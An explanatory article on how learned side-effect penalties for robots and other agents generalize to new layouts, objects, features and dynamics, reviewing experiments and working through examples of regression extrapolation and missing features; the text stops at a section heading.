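# How learned side-effect penalties generalize to new objects, states and environments

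## What a learned side-effect penalty is and what it can meet that is new

In research on artificial agents, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its environment that is not part of its task. It is negative if people mind it. An agent is any system that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a warehouse robot, a self-driving car or a game-playing program. Designers usually describe the goal carefully but leave out most of what surrounds it, so the agent has no reason to avoid disturbing what they left out. One remedy is to have people show which effects they mind, through answers, corrections or demonstrations, and to fit a function to that feedback. The agent then uses the function in places where nobody has given it feedback, and the function may or may not flag the right effects there.

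Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, describe a robot that has to push a box from one spot to another as fast as it can. Its designers specified how it moves and how long each move takes, but they overlooked the rug that lies across the shortest route. The robot pushes the box over the rug and dirties the rug, which is optimal behavior under an objective that measures only time.

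### States, rewards and penalties

Most of this literature describes such a problem as a Markov decision process, a model of decisions made in steps. A state is a description of the world at one moment. In the box-pushing problem, it has four features, or measured properties: the robot's two coordinates, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface it is on. In each state the robot picks an action, such as moving to the next square, and the dynamics of the environment give the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The task reward is the score for the assigned job; here every action is penalized for the one unit of time it takes. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and planning means searching for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

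The penalty function gives each state and action a second score, separate from the task reward, for its side effects. Pushing the box on bare floor might have a penalty of 0, and pushing it on the rug a penalty of 10. A designer can subtract some multiple of the penalty from the task reward. Saisubramanian and colleagues instead give the task reward priority, partly because minutes of delay and the price of cleaning a rug come in different units. Their robot considers only policies whose expected task reward is within a fixed amount, called the slack, of the best possible, and chooses the one with the lowest penalty. The slack limits how much task reward can be lost, but not how much harm the robot can do if the penalty function is wrong. A constraint is stricter: it is a learned rule that forbids a state or action, or caps a penalty, regardless of the task reward.

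People can give the feedback that a penalty is learned from in several ways, and each builds its own assumptions into the data. Under approval, the robot picks a state and an action and asks a person whether the action is acceptable there. A yes is recorded as a penalty of zero and a no as a fixed positive number. The robot therefore can't tell a smudge from a ruined rug if the person rejects every harmful action, and smudges get a penalty of zero if the person rejects only severe harm.

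Under correction, the person watches the robot act, stops it at a bad action and names a better one. The robot then marks every other action in that state as unacceptable, even those the person would have accepted. In robotics a correction is often a physical push on the machine, and *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds the option of moving things in the scene instead. Under demonstration, the person performs the whole task a few times, and the robot marks as harmful each of its planned actions that differs from what the person did. If the person happens to pass a table on the left where the robot would have gone right, the robot learns that going right is harmful.

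A regression fitted to these labels then assigns a cost to states and actions that nobody labelled. Everything that follows concerns that step.

### Why nobody can write the list

A designer worried about one side effect, such as breaking a vase, can write a penalty for it by hand. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that there are many possible side effects, and a robot moving a box might also short out a socket or damage the walls. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives three reasons such effects are hard to anticipate: no practical model contains every condition an action depends on or every consequence it has, customers use products in settings where developers didn't test them, and people differ, individually and by culture, in what they mind. In South Korea,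 a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a hazard discovered only after the machines were in use in Asia.

One way to avoid listing side effects is to penalize all change. Amodei and colleagues considered a penalty on the distance between the present state and the starting state, but rejected it as very naive because the agent would also resist natural changes and the actions of other people. It is better to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had stayed passive, though passivity is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying something heavy. Neither penalty distinguishes changes people mind from changes they welcome.

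### The 2016 proposal and its test

Amodei and colleagues proposed, among other approaches, a learned impact regularizer, an extra term in the agent's objective that discourages disruption and that the agent learns by training on many tasks. They argued that side effects are more similar across tasks than the tasks themselves are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over furniture. If designers train the side-effect component with its own separate parameters, they can transfer it to the next robot. A regularizer that has already proved safe on one task might also be easier to show safe on a new one.

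They also proposed a test in a toy world with a simple goal, such as moving a block, and obstacles such as vases. The goal stays the same while each episode presents a different random obstacle course, and the test is whether the agent learns to avoid the obstacles without being explicitly told to. Later tests would use real environments and, eventually, measure transfer to "totally new applications".

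The random courses differ greatly from the new applications. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reviewed 55 environments that researchers use, or could adapt, to test agents in situations they did not train on. They conclude that when training and test levels come from the same random generator, the test shows little more than that the agent has not memorised its training levels. They still recommend it as the field's ordinary standard, because researchers used to test agents in the same environment they had trained them in. But the generator builds each level from a single random number, so a researcher cannot easily say what is new about a test level.

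Two later projects came close to the 2016 test. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a grid world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating or removing patterns of cells, but it is surrounded by fragile green patterns that don't affect its score. Agents trained only on the score destroyed many of these green patterns.

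Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, then trained a separate "safe agent" in this world on a side-effect signal only, and penalized a task agent for straying from the actions the safe agent would have favoured. They trained a safe agent on removing cells in levels that stay still unless the agent acts, froze it, and reused it for creating cells in levels that change by themselves. On 100 levels not used in training, the reused safe agents mostly did about as well as newly trained ones, though the newly trained ones led to agents that finished sooner. This is evidence that a learned aversion to side effects can carry over to a different task. However, the cells and the rules stayed the same throughout, so the safe agent was not tested on new kinds of object. The side-effect signal also came from the simulator, whereas a household robot would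 depend on human judgements.

### Five kinds of novelty

The claim that a penalty function "generalizes to unseen states" can mean five different things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The mildest kind of novelty is a new layout of known features, such as a rug moved to the other corner. If the penalty function's inputs are surface type and whether the robot is pushing, it receives the same inputs as before, so it will be right in the new corner if it was right in the old one. The box-pushing experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues used just those two inputs, so their "unseen situations" are largely unseen squares of the floor.

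Familiar features can also appear in a new combination. Suppose people have judged that it is fine for the robot to push its box across tiles, and fine for it to cross the rug with nothing in front of it. If it then pushes the box across the rug, each feature is familiar, but the combination causes harm. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation. In their example, either friction or gravity varies during training while the other stays fixed, and both differ at once in the test. An agent trained this way has had no chance to learn how the two interact.

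A learned penalty can also meet new objects and new feature values, such as a laptop standing where the vase used to be or a floor with wet varnish on it. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) uses Monopoly to distinguish two kinds of novelty. A street with a different colour or rent is an attribute novelty, while a new type of building, alongside the usual houses and hotels, is a class novelty. According to Kirk and colleagues, it is easier to extrapolate to a value further along a known scale, such as a rug with a deeper pile than any in training, than to a new category that has no place on any scale. For entirely unseen values, they see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to generalize correctly without prior knowledge or further adaptation.

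The harmful property may also be one the agent does not represent. For example, two rugs may look identical to the robot's camera, though one is an antique that no cleaner can restore. Or the robot's description of the world may have no entry for surfaces, because surfaces never mattered for pushing boxes. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) separates novelty in the world from novelty in what the agent observes, and calls a change imperceptible when it is new in the world but produces no new observation. The agent cannot react to such a change directly. A safeguard that triggers on unfamiliar inputs will not trigger either, because the inputs are familiar.

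Finally, the task or the dynamics can change while the objects stay the same. The robot might now have to mop the room, so that the danger to the rug is water. Or somebody might have put the box on wheels, so that it keeps rolling after the robot lets go, and stopping just short of the rug no longer protects it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave more than one reward function consistent with all the feedback. These reward functions may lead to different behaviour once the dynamics change.

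Many new things are harmless, so detecting that something is new is a different problem from judging whether it is harmful. Boult and colleagues tested a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart and found that reasonable changes to gravity or to the strength of its pushes did not affect its performance, but a steady sideways force did. Similarly, a change in a rug's colour usually doesn't matter.

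### Two ways to be wrong

A penalty function can fail to penalize a harmful effect or penalize a harmless one. The first error can allow damage ranging from a mark on the wall that can be painted over to a broken vase that can't be repaired.

False alarms waste time, cause detours and needless questions, and sometimes keep the agent from finishing its task. The 2020 survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues describes self-driving cars in Boston that were instructed not to run into obstacles and stopped for seagulls that stood in the road and would not move. No learned penalty was involved, but a false alarm from one can have the same effect. In SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley penalized agents for each cell that differed from its starting state, and at the higher penalties the agents became inactive and never completed their goals. On one task, the comparison method used by Miret and colleagues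 caused very few side effects but did not complete it, so the agent would have looked safe to anyone who checked only its side-effect score.

People also discover the two errors in different ways. A missed harm tends to produce a complaint, which provides new data, though only after the harm is done. An agent that steers around a harmless object learns nothing from doing so, and the mistaken penalty can persist until somebody questions the detour.

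Which error is worse depends on the case. An owner might accept some dirt on the rug if the clean route takes ten times as long, but would presumably not accept damage to the antique to save the same time. Designers also choose between these errors when they decide how to treat effects that nobody has judged. They can treat all such effects as forbidden (default-deny), which risks false alarms, or as acceptable (default-allow), which risks misses.

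## How a fitted penalty scores situations it was not trained on

A fitted penalty function assigns a number to every state and action, so it sets a default for unjudged effects even if the designer never chose between default-deny and default-allow. The planner treats that number the same way whether it is based on hundreds of answers or none. The penalty for an unjudged effect depends on which feedback the designer collected, which model they fitted to it, and how they described the world to the model. That description can matter more than either the feedback or the choice of model.

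### Collect, fit, replan

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) introduced a three-step method, which Saisubramanian and colleagues described at greater length in 2022. First, the agent collects feedback, either from a person or by trying actions in a simulator that returns the penalty. Then it fits a model that predicts the penalty of any action in any state. Finally, it replans its task with the predicted penalties included.

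Their model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the surface code is below 1.5, and each sequence of answers leads to an endpoint, or leaf. The prediction at a leaf is the average penalty of the training examples that ended up there. Each tree learns from a different random resample of the data. The researchers chose the forest's settings by three-fold cross-validation. They fitted it on two thirds of the data, measured the error on the remaining third, rotated the thirds, and kept the settings with the lowest error. They remark that any regression technique could replace the forest, which is fair for surfaces that appear in the training data, but the choice of technique can reverse the prediction for other surfaces.

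The replanning step uses the slack, the amount of task reward the agent may give up to reduce side effects. Write Q(s, a) for the best expected task reward after taking action a in state s. The planner keeps an action only if

max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ

where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in that state, δ is the slack, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Among the actions that remain, the planner picks those with the lowest expected total penalty. In the 2022 experiments γ was 0.95, so the agent could give up a twentieth of the slack at any one step.

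To set the slack, the researchers solve the task twice, once with every action available and once without the harmful ones, and subtract the first completion time from the second. If the quickest route takes 20 minutes and the quickest clean route, meaning one with no harmful actions, takes 26, the slack is 6 minutes (leaving discounting aside). If there is no clean route, the calculation returns infinity and the user has to pick a number. The calculation assumes that the agent knows which actions are harmful. If it uses the learned penalty instead, errors in the penalty also affect the slack. For example, if the penalty wrongly marked an action on the only clean route as harmful, the side effect would look unavoidable.

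Replanning can also fail when the penalty function is perfect. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) let a box-pushing agent wrap the box in a protective sheet at a cost of 5, and set the slack, the extra task cost allowed for avoiding side effects, to 5 as well. With γ at 0.99, the agent could use only 0.05 of the slack at any one step, so the planner ruled out wrapping and the agent dirtied the rug. On larger grids, with slacks of 15 to 25 percent of the task cost and a perfect penalty model, the same planner still caused the side effect in about 97 percent of box-pushing runs and in every driving run. In box-pushing, a planner that let the agent use the whole slack at once caused no side effects with a slack of 20 or 25 percent, but found no acceptable plan at 15 percent.

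This makes it harder to interpret experiments that measure only how much harm the replanned agent does. The planner can cause a bad score, and a good score doesn't prove that the penalty is right everywhere, because the agent may never reach the situations where the penalty is wrong.

### What changed between training and test

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on two problems, each with five versions of a 15 by 15 grid, and averaged the results over 100 trials of planning and execution. In box-pushing, moving the box across one type of surface carries a penalty of 10, a second type 5, and anything else 0. The five versions differ in where the box starts and where the harmful surfaces lie. In the driving problem, a car crosses a grid with puddles. It tries to minimize a total that grows by 1 for each fast move and 2 for each slow move, so it has a reason to drive fast, but driving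 fast through a puddle splashes water. The penalty for a splash is 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, trained the agent for the driving problem on one grid. They then generated five test grids by randomly changing the start, goal, puddles and pedestrians.

The box-pushing forest has two inputs (pushing or not, and one of three surfaces), which make six combinations. The driving forest has three yes-or-no inputs (high speed, puddle, pedestrian nearby), so at most eight combinations. Once the training data contain a few examples of each combination, either forest amounts to a lookup table with six or eight rows.

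Such a table is still useful. A penalty fitted to grid coordinates would fail the same test, because it would still protect the square where the rug used to be. But the designers did much of the generalizing themselves when they chose to base the penalty on surface type instead of location.

The tests would have been harder if a combination had been missing from training. Suppose the car had driven fast through puddles and had passed pedestrians, but never both at once. Every splash in the data would carry a penalty of 5, so splitting on pedestrians would not improve a tree's predictions once it had split on speed and puddles. The tree would most likely predict 5 for drenching somebody, which is half the true penalty.

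Some harms also depend on the whole run rather than a single move. A user might tolerate one splash but not a car that splashes people all the way across town. Srivastava and colleagues fitted penalties of this kind with a finite state controller, which moves between a few internal nodes during the run and classifies the run at the end. In their box-pushing problem, the harm was mild if the robot dirtied no more than a quarter of the rug and severe beyond that. After training on 75 runs, a controller with eight nodes classified 91 percent of 305 other runs correctly, compared with 67 percent for one with four nodes. In the driving problem, a controller with seven nodes classified 89 percent of 1,155 test runs correctly.

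These sequences are new, which is a bigger change than a new layout. But the controller's inputs were a short list of facts, such as "puddle with pedestrians" and "high speed". The designers supplied both the list and the rule for recognizing each fact, so a new kind of hazard would not be on the list.

### Where the labels fall

Feedback formats differ in which states they cover, and a model has to extrapolate to the rest. Saisubramanian and colleagues add random queries to the formats already described. In a random query, the agent picks a state and an action at random and the person gives the exact penalty. They admit this is unrealistic, since few people could put an exact number on the harm of an arbitrary action, but it is a useful benchmark.

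Corrections reduced side effects with few samples. Random queries and strict approval, in which the person rejects every harmful action, reduced them greatly with 500 samples. Lenient approval, in which the person rejects only severe harm, did worse. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more did not always reduce harm further.

This is partly because the formats put their labels in different places. Random queries and approval spread labels over the whole grid, so every surface is likely to get some, but the person has to judge isolated moves, many of which the robot would never make. Corrections concentrate labels on the route the robot already takes. This is efficient because the robot is about to do damage there, but the labelled states are all neighbours, and surfaces off the route get no labels.

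In demonstrations, most labels fall along the person's route. If the person stays well away from the rug, the data contain few examples of harm and none from the rug. The robot may therefore learn less about the rug from a careful demonstrator than from a careless one who is stopped halfway across it.

Agents that explored on their own had the narrowest coverage. They followed their original plan but took a random action with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the version. All three versions learned enough within a reasonable number of episodes. The researchers' explanation is that states near the original route are often the critical ones for the task, so knowing the penalties there is often enough.

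That explanation is plausible for these grids, but replanning is meant to change the route. Suppose the quickest route crosses a rug and some tiles, and the person corrects the robot on the rug. The new route might cross a wooden floor that the old one never touched. All the feedback is about rug and tiles, so the penalty for the wooden floor is an extrapolation. The agent has left its training data even though the environment hasn't changed. Collecting feedback on the new route and fitting again would help, but it would take more of the person's time.

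The ranking of the formats changed when every route to the goal crossed a harmful surface. The agent then had to know which surface was worse, which it can't learn from strict approval. Strict approval did worse, while demonstrations caught up with the other formats. For these runs, the researchers set the slack at 15 percent of the expected task cost.

Another planner added the task reward and a weighted side-effect penalty into one score instead of using the strict priority. It performed poorly at every budget with a penalty learned from random queries, but far better with a perfect penalty model, sometimes about as well as an agent that knew every side effect in advance. At least for this planner, then, prediction errors made a large difference, even within familiar layouts. All of these results depend on the surface type being among the model's inputs; feedback was less effective without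 it.

### Letting the agent choose the format

An agent could mix feedback formats if each covers some states well and others badly. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses which states to ask about and which format to use. It first groups states with similar features, because side effects tend to go with particular features. In each round it draws at least one state from every cluster, and more from clusters where people's answers differed most from the model's previous predictions. It then picks a format, such as approval, correction, demonstration or a choice between two actions. It weighs how much the model has learned from the format so far, how likely the person is to answer and how much effort an answer takes, and adds a bonus for formats it has seldom used. A random forest trained on the answers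 classifies each action as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10.

The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

Σ p(l) log( p(l) / q(l) )

The sum runs over the three labels l, where p(l) is the share of a state's actions with label l according to the feedback, and q(l) is the share according to the model. In the paper's worked example, the model starts by assuming that all four actions in a state are harmless, so its shares are 1, 0 and 0. The person then rejects one action, which counts as severe, and the shares from the feedback become 0.75, 0 and 0.25. The large disagreement shifts later queries toward that cluster.

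As written, the formula gives infinity in this example because it divides 0.25 by 0. An implementation has to replace the zeros with some small number, and the size of that number affects how strongly a surprise counts. The shares also don't show which action is harmful. If the person labels only the first action severe and the model labels only the third severe, the shares match and the divergence is zero. Because the method uses a low divergence as a signal to stop asking, it could stop with the wrong action marked severe.

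Anand and colleagues tested the method in three simulated problems. In the first, a robot crosses a city where the penalty is 5 for driving over grass and 10 for grass with a puddle. In the second, the penalty for breaking a vase is 5 on carpet and 10 on a hard floor. In the third, a robot pushes a box through hazard zones and can avoid the harm by wrapping the box first. The adaptive method caused about as little harm as the best alternative, or less.

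The agent with the fitted penalty sometimes took a longer route. In the city, its average task cost was 64.8, compared with 36.1 for an agent that ignored side effects and 51.4 for one that knew all the penalties. The fully informed agent also sets the lower bound on harm, so the extra 13 units of task cost did not reduce harm any further. Some of them probably came from detours around things that didn't need avoiding. In the vase problem, the task cost was 52.7, slightly below the fully informed agent's 54.5.

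For generalization, the number of situations matters more than these scores. The city model has two inputs, the surface (concrete or grass) and whether there is a puddle. Puddles occur only on grass, so the only possible combinations are concrete, dry grass and wet grass. The researchers used three clusters, and the method draws from every cluster in every round. If the person answers, a single round can cover every kind of place the robot will encounter. Later rounds add labels for particular actions and correct mistakes, but they can't introduce a new surface.

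The researchers also ran a study with 30 people and a real robot arm, which had to carry a plush toy and a rigid box across a table with fragile and sturdy obstacles. The average penalty was 3.83 with the adaptive method, 5.00 with an earlier method that also selects feedback formats, 10.50 when the arm asked only for demonstrations, and 11.55 when it asked about randomly chosen states. The adaptive method's standard error was 1.21, so its lead over the earlier method is slight, but it did much better than the other two. This is good evidence that an agent learns more from a person with limited patience when it chooses its questions well. But the arm made its final run in the workspace it had asked about, so the study did not test any new objects.

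### A surface nobody has judged

None of these experiments shows what a fitted penalty does with a new kind of thing, but we can work out a small example by hand. Suppose the three surfaces in box-pushing are a silk rug (code 1, penalty 10), a doormat (code 2, penalty 5) and tiles (code 3, penalty 0). The robot has plenty of accurate feedback on all three. It then comes to a floor with wet varnish, which the software registers as surface 4.

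A decision tree trained on the codes splits them at 1.5 and 2.5. The varnish's code, 4, is above both thresholds, so it falls in the same leaf as the tiles and the tree predicts 0.

A straight line fits the training data perfectly too. Its equation is

penalty = 15 − 5 × code

and for the varnish it gives −5. A negative penalty is a reward. A planner that minimizes the total penalty will send the robot out of its way to push the box through the varnish, as far as the slack allows. Straight lines are not an eccentric choice here: some of the work on physical corrections that *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* reviews has robots learn weights from people's pushes, and the usual model of this kind is a weighted sum of features.

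Because surface codes are names rather than quantities, a statistician would replace them with indicators, a separate yes-or-no input for each surface. A regularized model, whose fitting procedure discourages large weights, then learns one weight for each surface in the training data. For the varnish, all three indicators are zero, so the model predicts 0 if it has no intercept (a constant added to every prediction). With an intercept and equal amounts of data on each surface, it predicts 5, the average of the three known penalties.

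The codes are arbitrary. If the software had registered the varnish as surface 0, the tree would have grouped it with the silk rug and predicted a penalty of 10. The designer might also have numbered the old surfaces in reverse, with tiles as 1 and the rug as 3. The table gives the predicted penalty for the varnish in each case.

| Model | Varnish coded 4 | Varnish coded 0 | Varnish coded 4, old codes reversed |
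|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree on the code | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Straight line on the code | −5 | 15 | 15 |
| Indicators, regularized, no intercept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Indicators, regularized, with intercept | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every cell has the same varnish and the same feedback. The tree and the line reproduce the penalties of the three known surfaces exactly, and the regularized models come close. Yet the predictions for the varnish range from −5 to 15, and none of them is based on data about varnish. A designer who fits the model without an intercept has in effect adopted default-allow for new surfaces, possibly without noticing.

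Indicators also don't determine which penalty a tree gives the varnish. One tree might split on the rug indicator and then the doormat indicator, which groups the varnish with the tiles and gives it a penalty of 0. Another might split on the tiles indicator and then the doormat indicator, which groups the varnish with the rug, at 10. With equal data on each surface, the usual splitting rule rates both trees equally, so the choice between them is random, and a forest that averages many such trees gives the varnish a penalty near 5.

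One advantage of a forest over the line is that it can't predict a reward when the training data contain none, because its predictions are averages of the penalties in those data. But for the same reason it can't predict a penalty above 10, even if the varnish costs twenty times as much to repair as the rug.

Ordinary cross-validation would not reveal any of this, since each random third of the data contains all three surfaces. A more demanding check is to leave out one surface at a time, fit the model to the other two and test its prediction for the missing one. Fitted to the rug and the doormat, the line correctly predicts 0 for the tiles, and it gets the other two surfaces right as well. The tree is off by 5 every time. A careful designer would therefore choose the line, which would then reward the robot with 5 points for each push through the varnish. The line does well on this check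 only because the surfaces happened to be numbered in order of harm and in equal steps.

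## Effects on things the agent does not perceive or represent

Many side effects involve things for which the model has no input, because no sensor detects them or because the designers left them out of the agent's description of the world. A fitted penalty depends only on its inputs, so two situations that produce the same inputs get the same penalty, even if a rug is ruined in one of them.

### Averaging over the rug

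Take a robot whose penalty model has a single input, whether the robot is pushing the box. People have judged many of its pushes. In 30 percent of them the box was on a rug, with a penalty of 10, and in the rest it was on tiles, with a penalty of 0. A regression that minimizes squared error predicts the average label for each input, so it predicts

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3

for every push, on rug and tiles alike. Suppose the direct route takes ten pushes, three of them across the rug, and a detour takes fourteen, all on tiles.

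| Route | Pushes | Pushes on the rug | True penalty | Learned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Detour | 14 | 0 | 0 | 42 |

The learned total penalty for the direct route happens to be correct, but the robot still picks the wrong route. Every push receives the same penalty, so the route with the fewest pushes has the lowest total, and the robot would have taken that route without any feedback. More slack doesn't help, because the robot has no reason to use it for a detour.

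Other fitting methods give a different number, but it is still the same for every push. A classifier that follows the majority labels every push harmless. A rule that takes the worst label for each input gives every push a 10, so the whole job looks harmful. The 3 also depends partly on where the robot was when people judged it, so it is too high for a flat with no rugs and too low for a carpeted one.

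The robot's coordinates could stand in for the missing input, but only until somebody moves the rug.

Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of 3 more precise. With 100 labels the standard error of the average is about 0.46, and with 10,000 it is about 0.05. If a designer measures uncertainty by fitting several models to different samples of the data, the models will all give estimates of roughly 3. A detector for unfamiliar inputs will not react to a rug either. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) argue that uncertainty estimates mislead when the agent's description of the world is too poor, and that novelty detection needs the features that are missing.

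The labels contain a clue to the missing feature, since they are all either 0 or 10 and that gap never narrows. But the usual regression assumes each label is a true value plus random error, so it treats the gap as noise, as if the person kept changing their mind. A designer could check whether it is noise by asking about each square of floor several times. If the answers agree for each square but differ between squares, the model probably lacks a feature.

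### Removing the features on purpose

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this in 2022 by removing the inputs that determined the harm. In the box-pushing model, they left out the surface type and kept only whether the robot was pushing. In the driving model, they left out puddles and pedestrians and kept only the car's speed. These omissions are realistic because neither task requires the missing features. The researchers then repeated the training with human feedback and with the agent's own exploration, and report that both learning and the ability to avoid harm suffered. More feedback would not fix this, because further labels only bring each prediction closer to the average for all states that share the remaining features.

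The car can still learn that slow driving never splashes anyone and that fast driving sometimes does. On a route of 20 moves with two puddles, driving fast throughout has a total cost of 20, slowing down only for the puddles has a cost of 22, and driving slowly all the way has a cost of 40. A car that can't detect puddles could therefore avoid every splash by always driving slowly, but only if its owner accepts double the cost of driving fast. The box-pushing robot has no such option, because its job is to push the box.

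Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest using the expected penalty when one description covers several real situations of different severity. In the rug example, the expected penalty is 3. This figure is sensible for estimating total damage, but it does not help the robot choose between the two floors.

### Models that keep only what the task needs

Designers choose the features of a model they write by hand, but when an agent learns its model from data such as images, the training procedure determines which features the model keeps. Suppose the procedure rewards only correct predictions of where the box will end up. A dirty rug doesn't change where the box goes, so the model can predict perfectly while giving clean and dirty rugs the same internal description. A penalty fitted to that description still can't penalize the agent for dirtying the rug.

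*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) discusses this danger for symbolic planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that makes certain statements true. These statements, such as "the box is at the door", are called fluents because their truth can change. When one person writes both the model and the goal, the two usually fit together. With a learned model, the person who sets the goal may not know which fluents exist, or how small an object has to be for the model to count it as "small". If the model has no fluent for a dirty rug, even someone who foresees the danger cannot directly tell the planner to keep the rug clean.

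They also see an opportunity in learned general-purpose models. One with a large vocabulary might include vases and rugs that the person setting the goal never thought about, and a planner could then try to leave them unchanged. In their example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. Because the model represents which squares are oily, a planner can work out that cleaning a few of them would let the animals through.

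But people wrote those fluents by hand, so Klassen and his co-authors call for algorithms that learn more of an action's effects than a particular goal requires. Their position paper does not include tests of a learned vocabulary. The basic claim hardly needs an experiment, because a penalty cannot use a distinction that the model has discarded. It is still unclear whether a learning algorithm can keep the right extra details without being told what people care about.

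Richer descriptions also require more computing time. Adding ten yes-or-no features multiplies the number of possible states by about a thousand, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that expanding the state this way can make the original task too hard to plan.

### Harm that depends on what happened earlier

Their own work concerns missing information about the past. A car's state may include the puddle in front of it but not how many puddles it has already driven through. The finite state controllers from the previous section add a small memory outside the state.

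At each step, the controller moves to another node with a probability that depends on its current node and on which of the listed facts are true of the latest move.

The training data are complete runs, each labelled with its severity. Nobody specifies which node the controller should occupy at each step, so Srivastava and colleagues use expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. The method starts with guessed probabilities, estimates which nodes the controller probably passed through in each run, adjusts the probabilities to fit those estimates, and repeats the last two steps.

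The number of nodes limits how much the controller can remember. In box-pushing, a four-node controller has only two nodes left after the start and end nodes, which may be too few to keep count of the dirtied area. Its F1 score for severe harm was 0.45, compared with 0.83 for eight nodes. (An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms.)

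The planner treats the controller's node as part of the state, so the same puddle can have different consequences early and late in a drive. In the driving problem, splashing through puddles on more than a quarter of the route caused mild harm, and splashing near pedestrians caused severe harm. The original plan caused severe harm in every run. With a seven-node controller and a slack of 15 percent, the new plan caused no mild or severe harm in 10,000 simulated runs.

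The "unseen data" used to measure the controllers' accuracy came from further runs of the same problem, in which an agent mostly followed its best plan for the task and sometimes took a random action. The researchers also chose the controller sizes using the test results, which probably makes the reported accuracies slightly too high. More importantly, a car can't count puddles it can't detect, however many nodes its controller has, and Srivastava and colleagues left partial observation to future work.

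### Learning where the blind spots are

An agent whose representation lacks a feature might still learn where that omission is dangerous. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe a car trained in a simulator that had no ambulances. On a real road, the car represents an ambulance the same way as a big white car, so it drives on instead of pulling over.

An observation is a blind spot if the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that produces that observation. One rejected action is therefore enough to mark a blind spot, provided the person judged the action directly. A hundred approvals don't rule out a blind spot. If the agent can't tell ambulances from other big white vehicles, for example, the next one it sees might be an ambulance. Averaging the judgments would give the single rejection too little weight.

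The agent first collects corrections or demonstrations. An algorithm then estimates how reliable the resulting labels are and combines conflicting labels for the same observation. This step matters most for demonstrations, because an action that differs from the person's may still be harmless. A random forest then predicts which other observations are likely to be blind spots, and the agent asks for help when it encounters one.

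The forest can only do this if blind spots tend to occur with features the agent represents, such as size in the case of ambulances, which tend to be large. In the rug example, the robot has only one input, so the definition makes every push a blind spot and the robot would have to ask each time.

One of the two test problems was a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. The agent trained with good fruit only. In the test version, bad fruit sometimes fell on the right half of the screen. The agent's input did not include the type of fruit, but it did include each fruit's position, so the agent could learn that the right half was risky.

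When a strict reviewer judged randomly chosen situations, the F1 score on observations without feedback was 0.99, compared with 0.46 for corrections and 0.48 for demonstrations. Random sampling covers the whole game, but a person can't place a real car in random emergencies. The observations without feedback came from the same game as those with feedback, and if bad fruit began to fall on the left, the map of blind spots would be wrong there.

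The second game was a version of Flappy Bird. The agent had to fly low near copper pipes but could not distinguish them from steel ones. With a lenient reviewer, who rejected only the more dangerous actions, an agent that never asked for help scored −316 and one that always asked scored 12.7. An agent that had learned its blind spots from corrections asked in 14 percent of cases and scored −125, which was much better than never asking but still far from safe. One version that learned from demonstrations asked in only 5 percent of cases and scored −373, worse than never asking. The demonstrator had flown low from the start, so the agent wrongly learned that the first part of the flight was safe.

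Identifying blind spots more accurately doesn't always improve the agent's behaviour. In the fruit game, when demonstrators chose acceptable but imperfect actions, safe observations became much easier to separate from blind spots, and the accuracy of the combined labels rose from 48 to 93 percent. But the agent's reward fell from 45 to −10, because the algorithm underestimated how common blind spots were and the agent therefore asked for help about half as often.

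Other methods try to identify the missing feature. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and Nushi (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, used demonstrations to identify features that a person relied on and the agent lacked, and then passed control between the person and the agent. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) infers an agent's blind spots from its behaviour. In one test, the method inferred from the agent's choices that the agent could not distinguish red from green. Ordinary mistakes can look like additional blind spots, so the method also estimates how error-prone the agent is.

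### Adding a feature or changing the room

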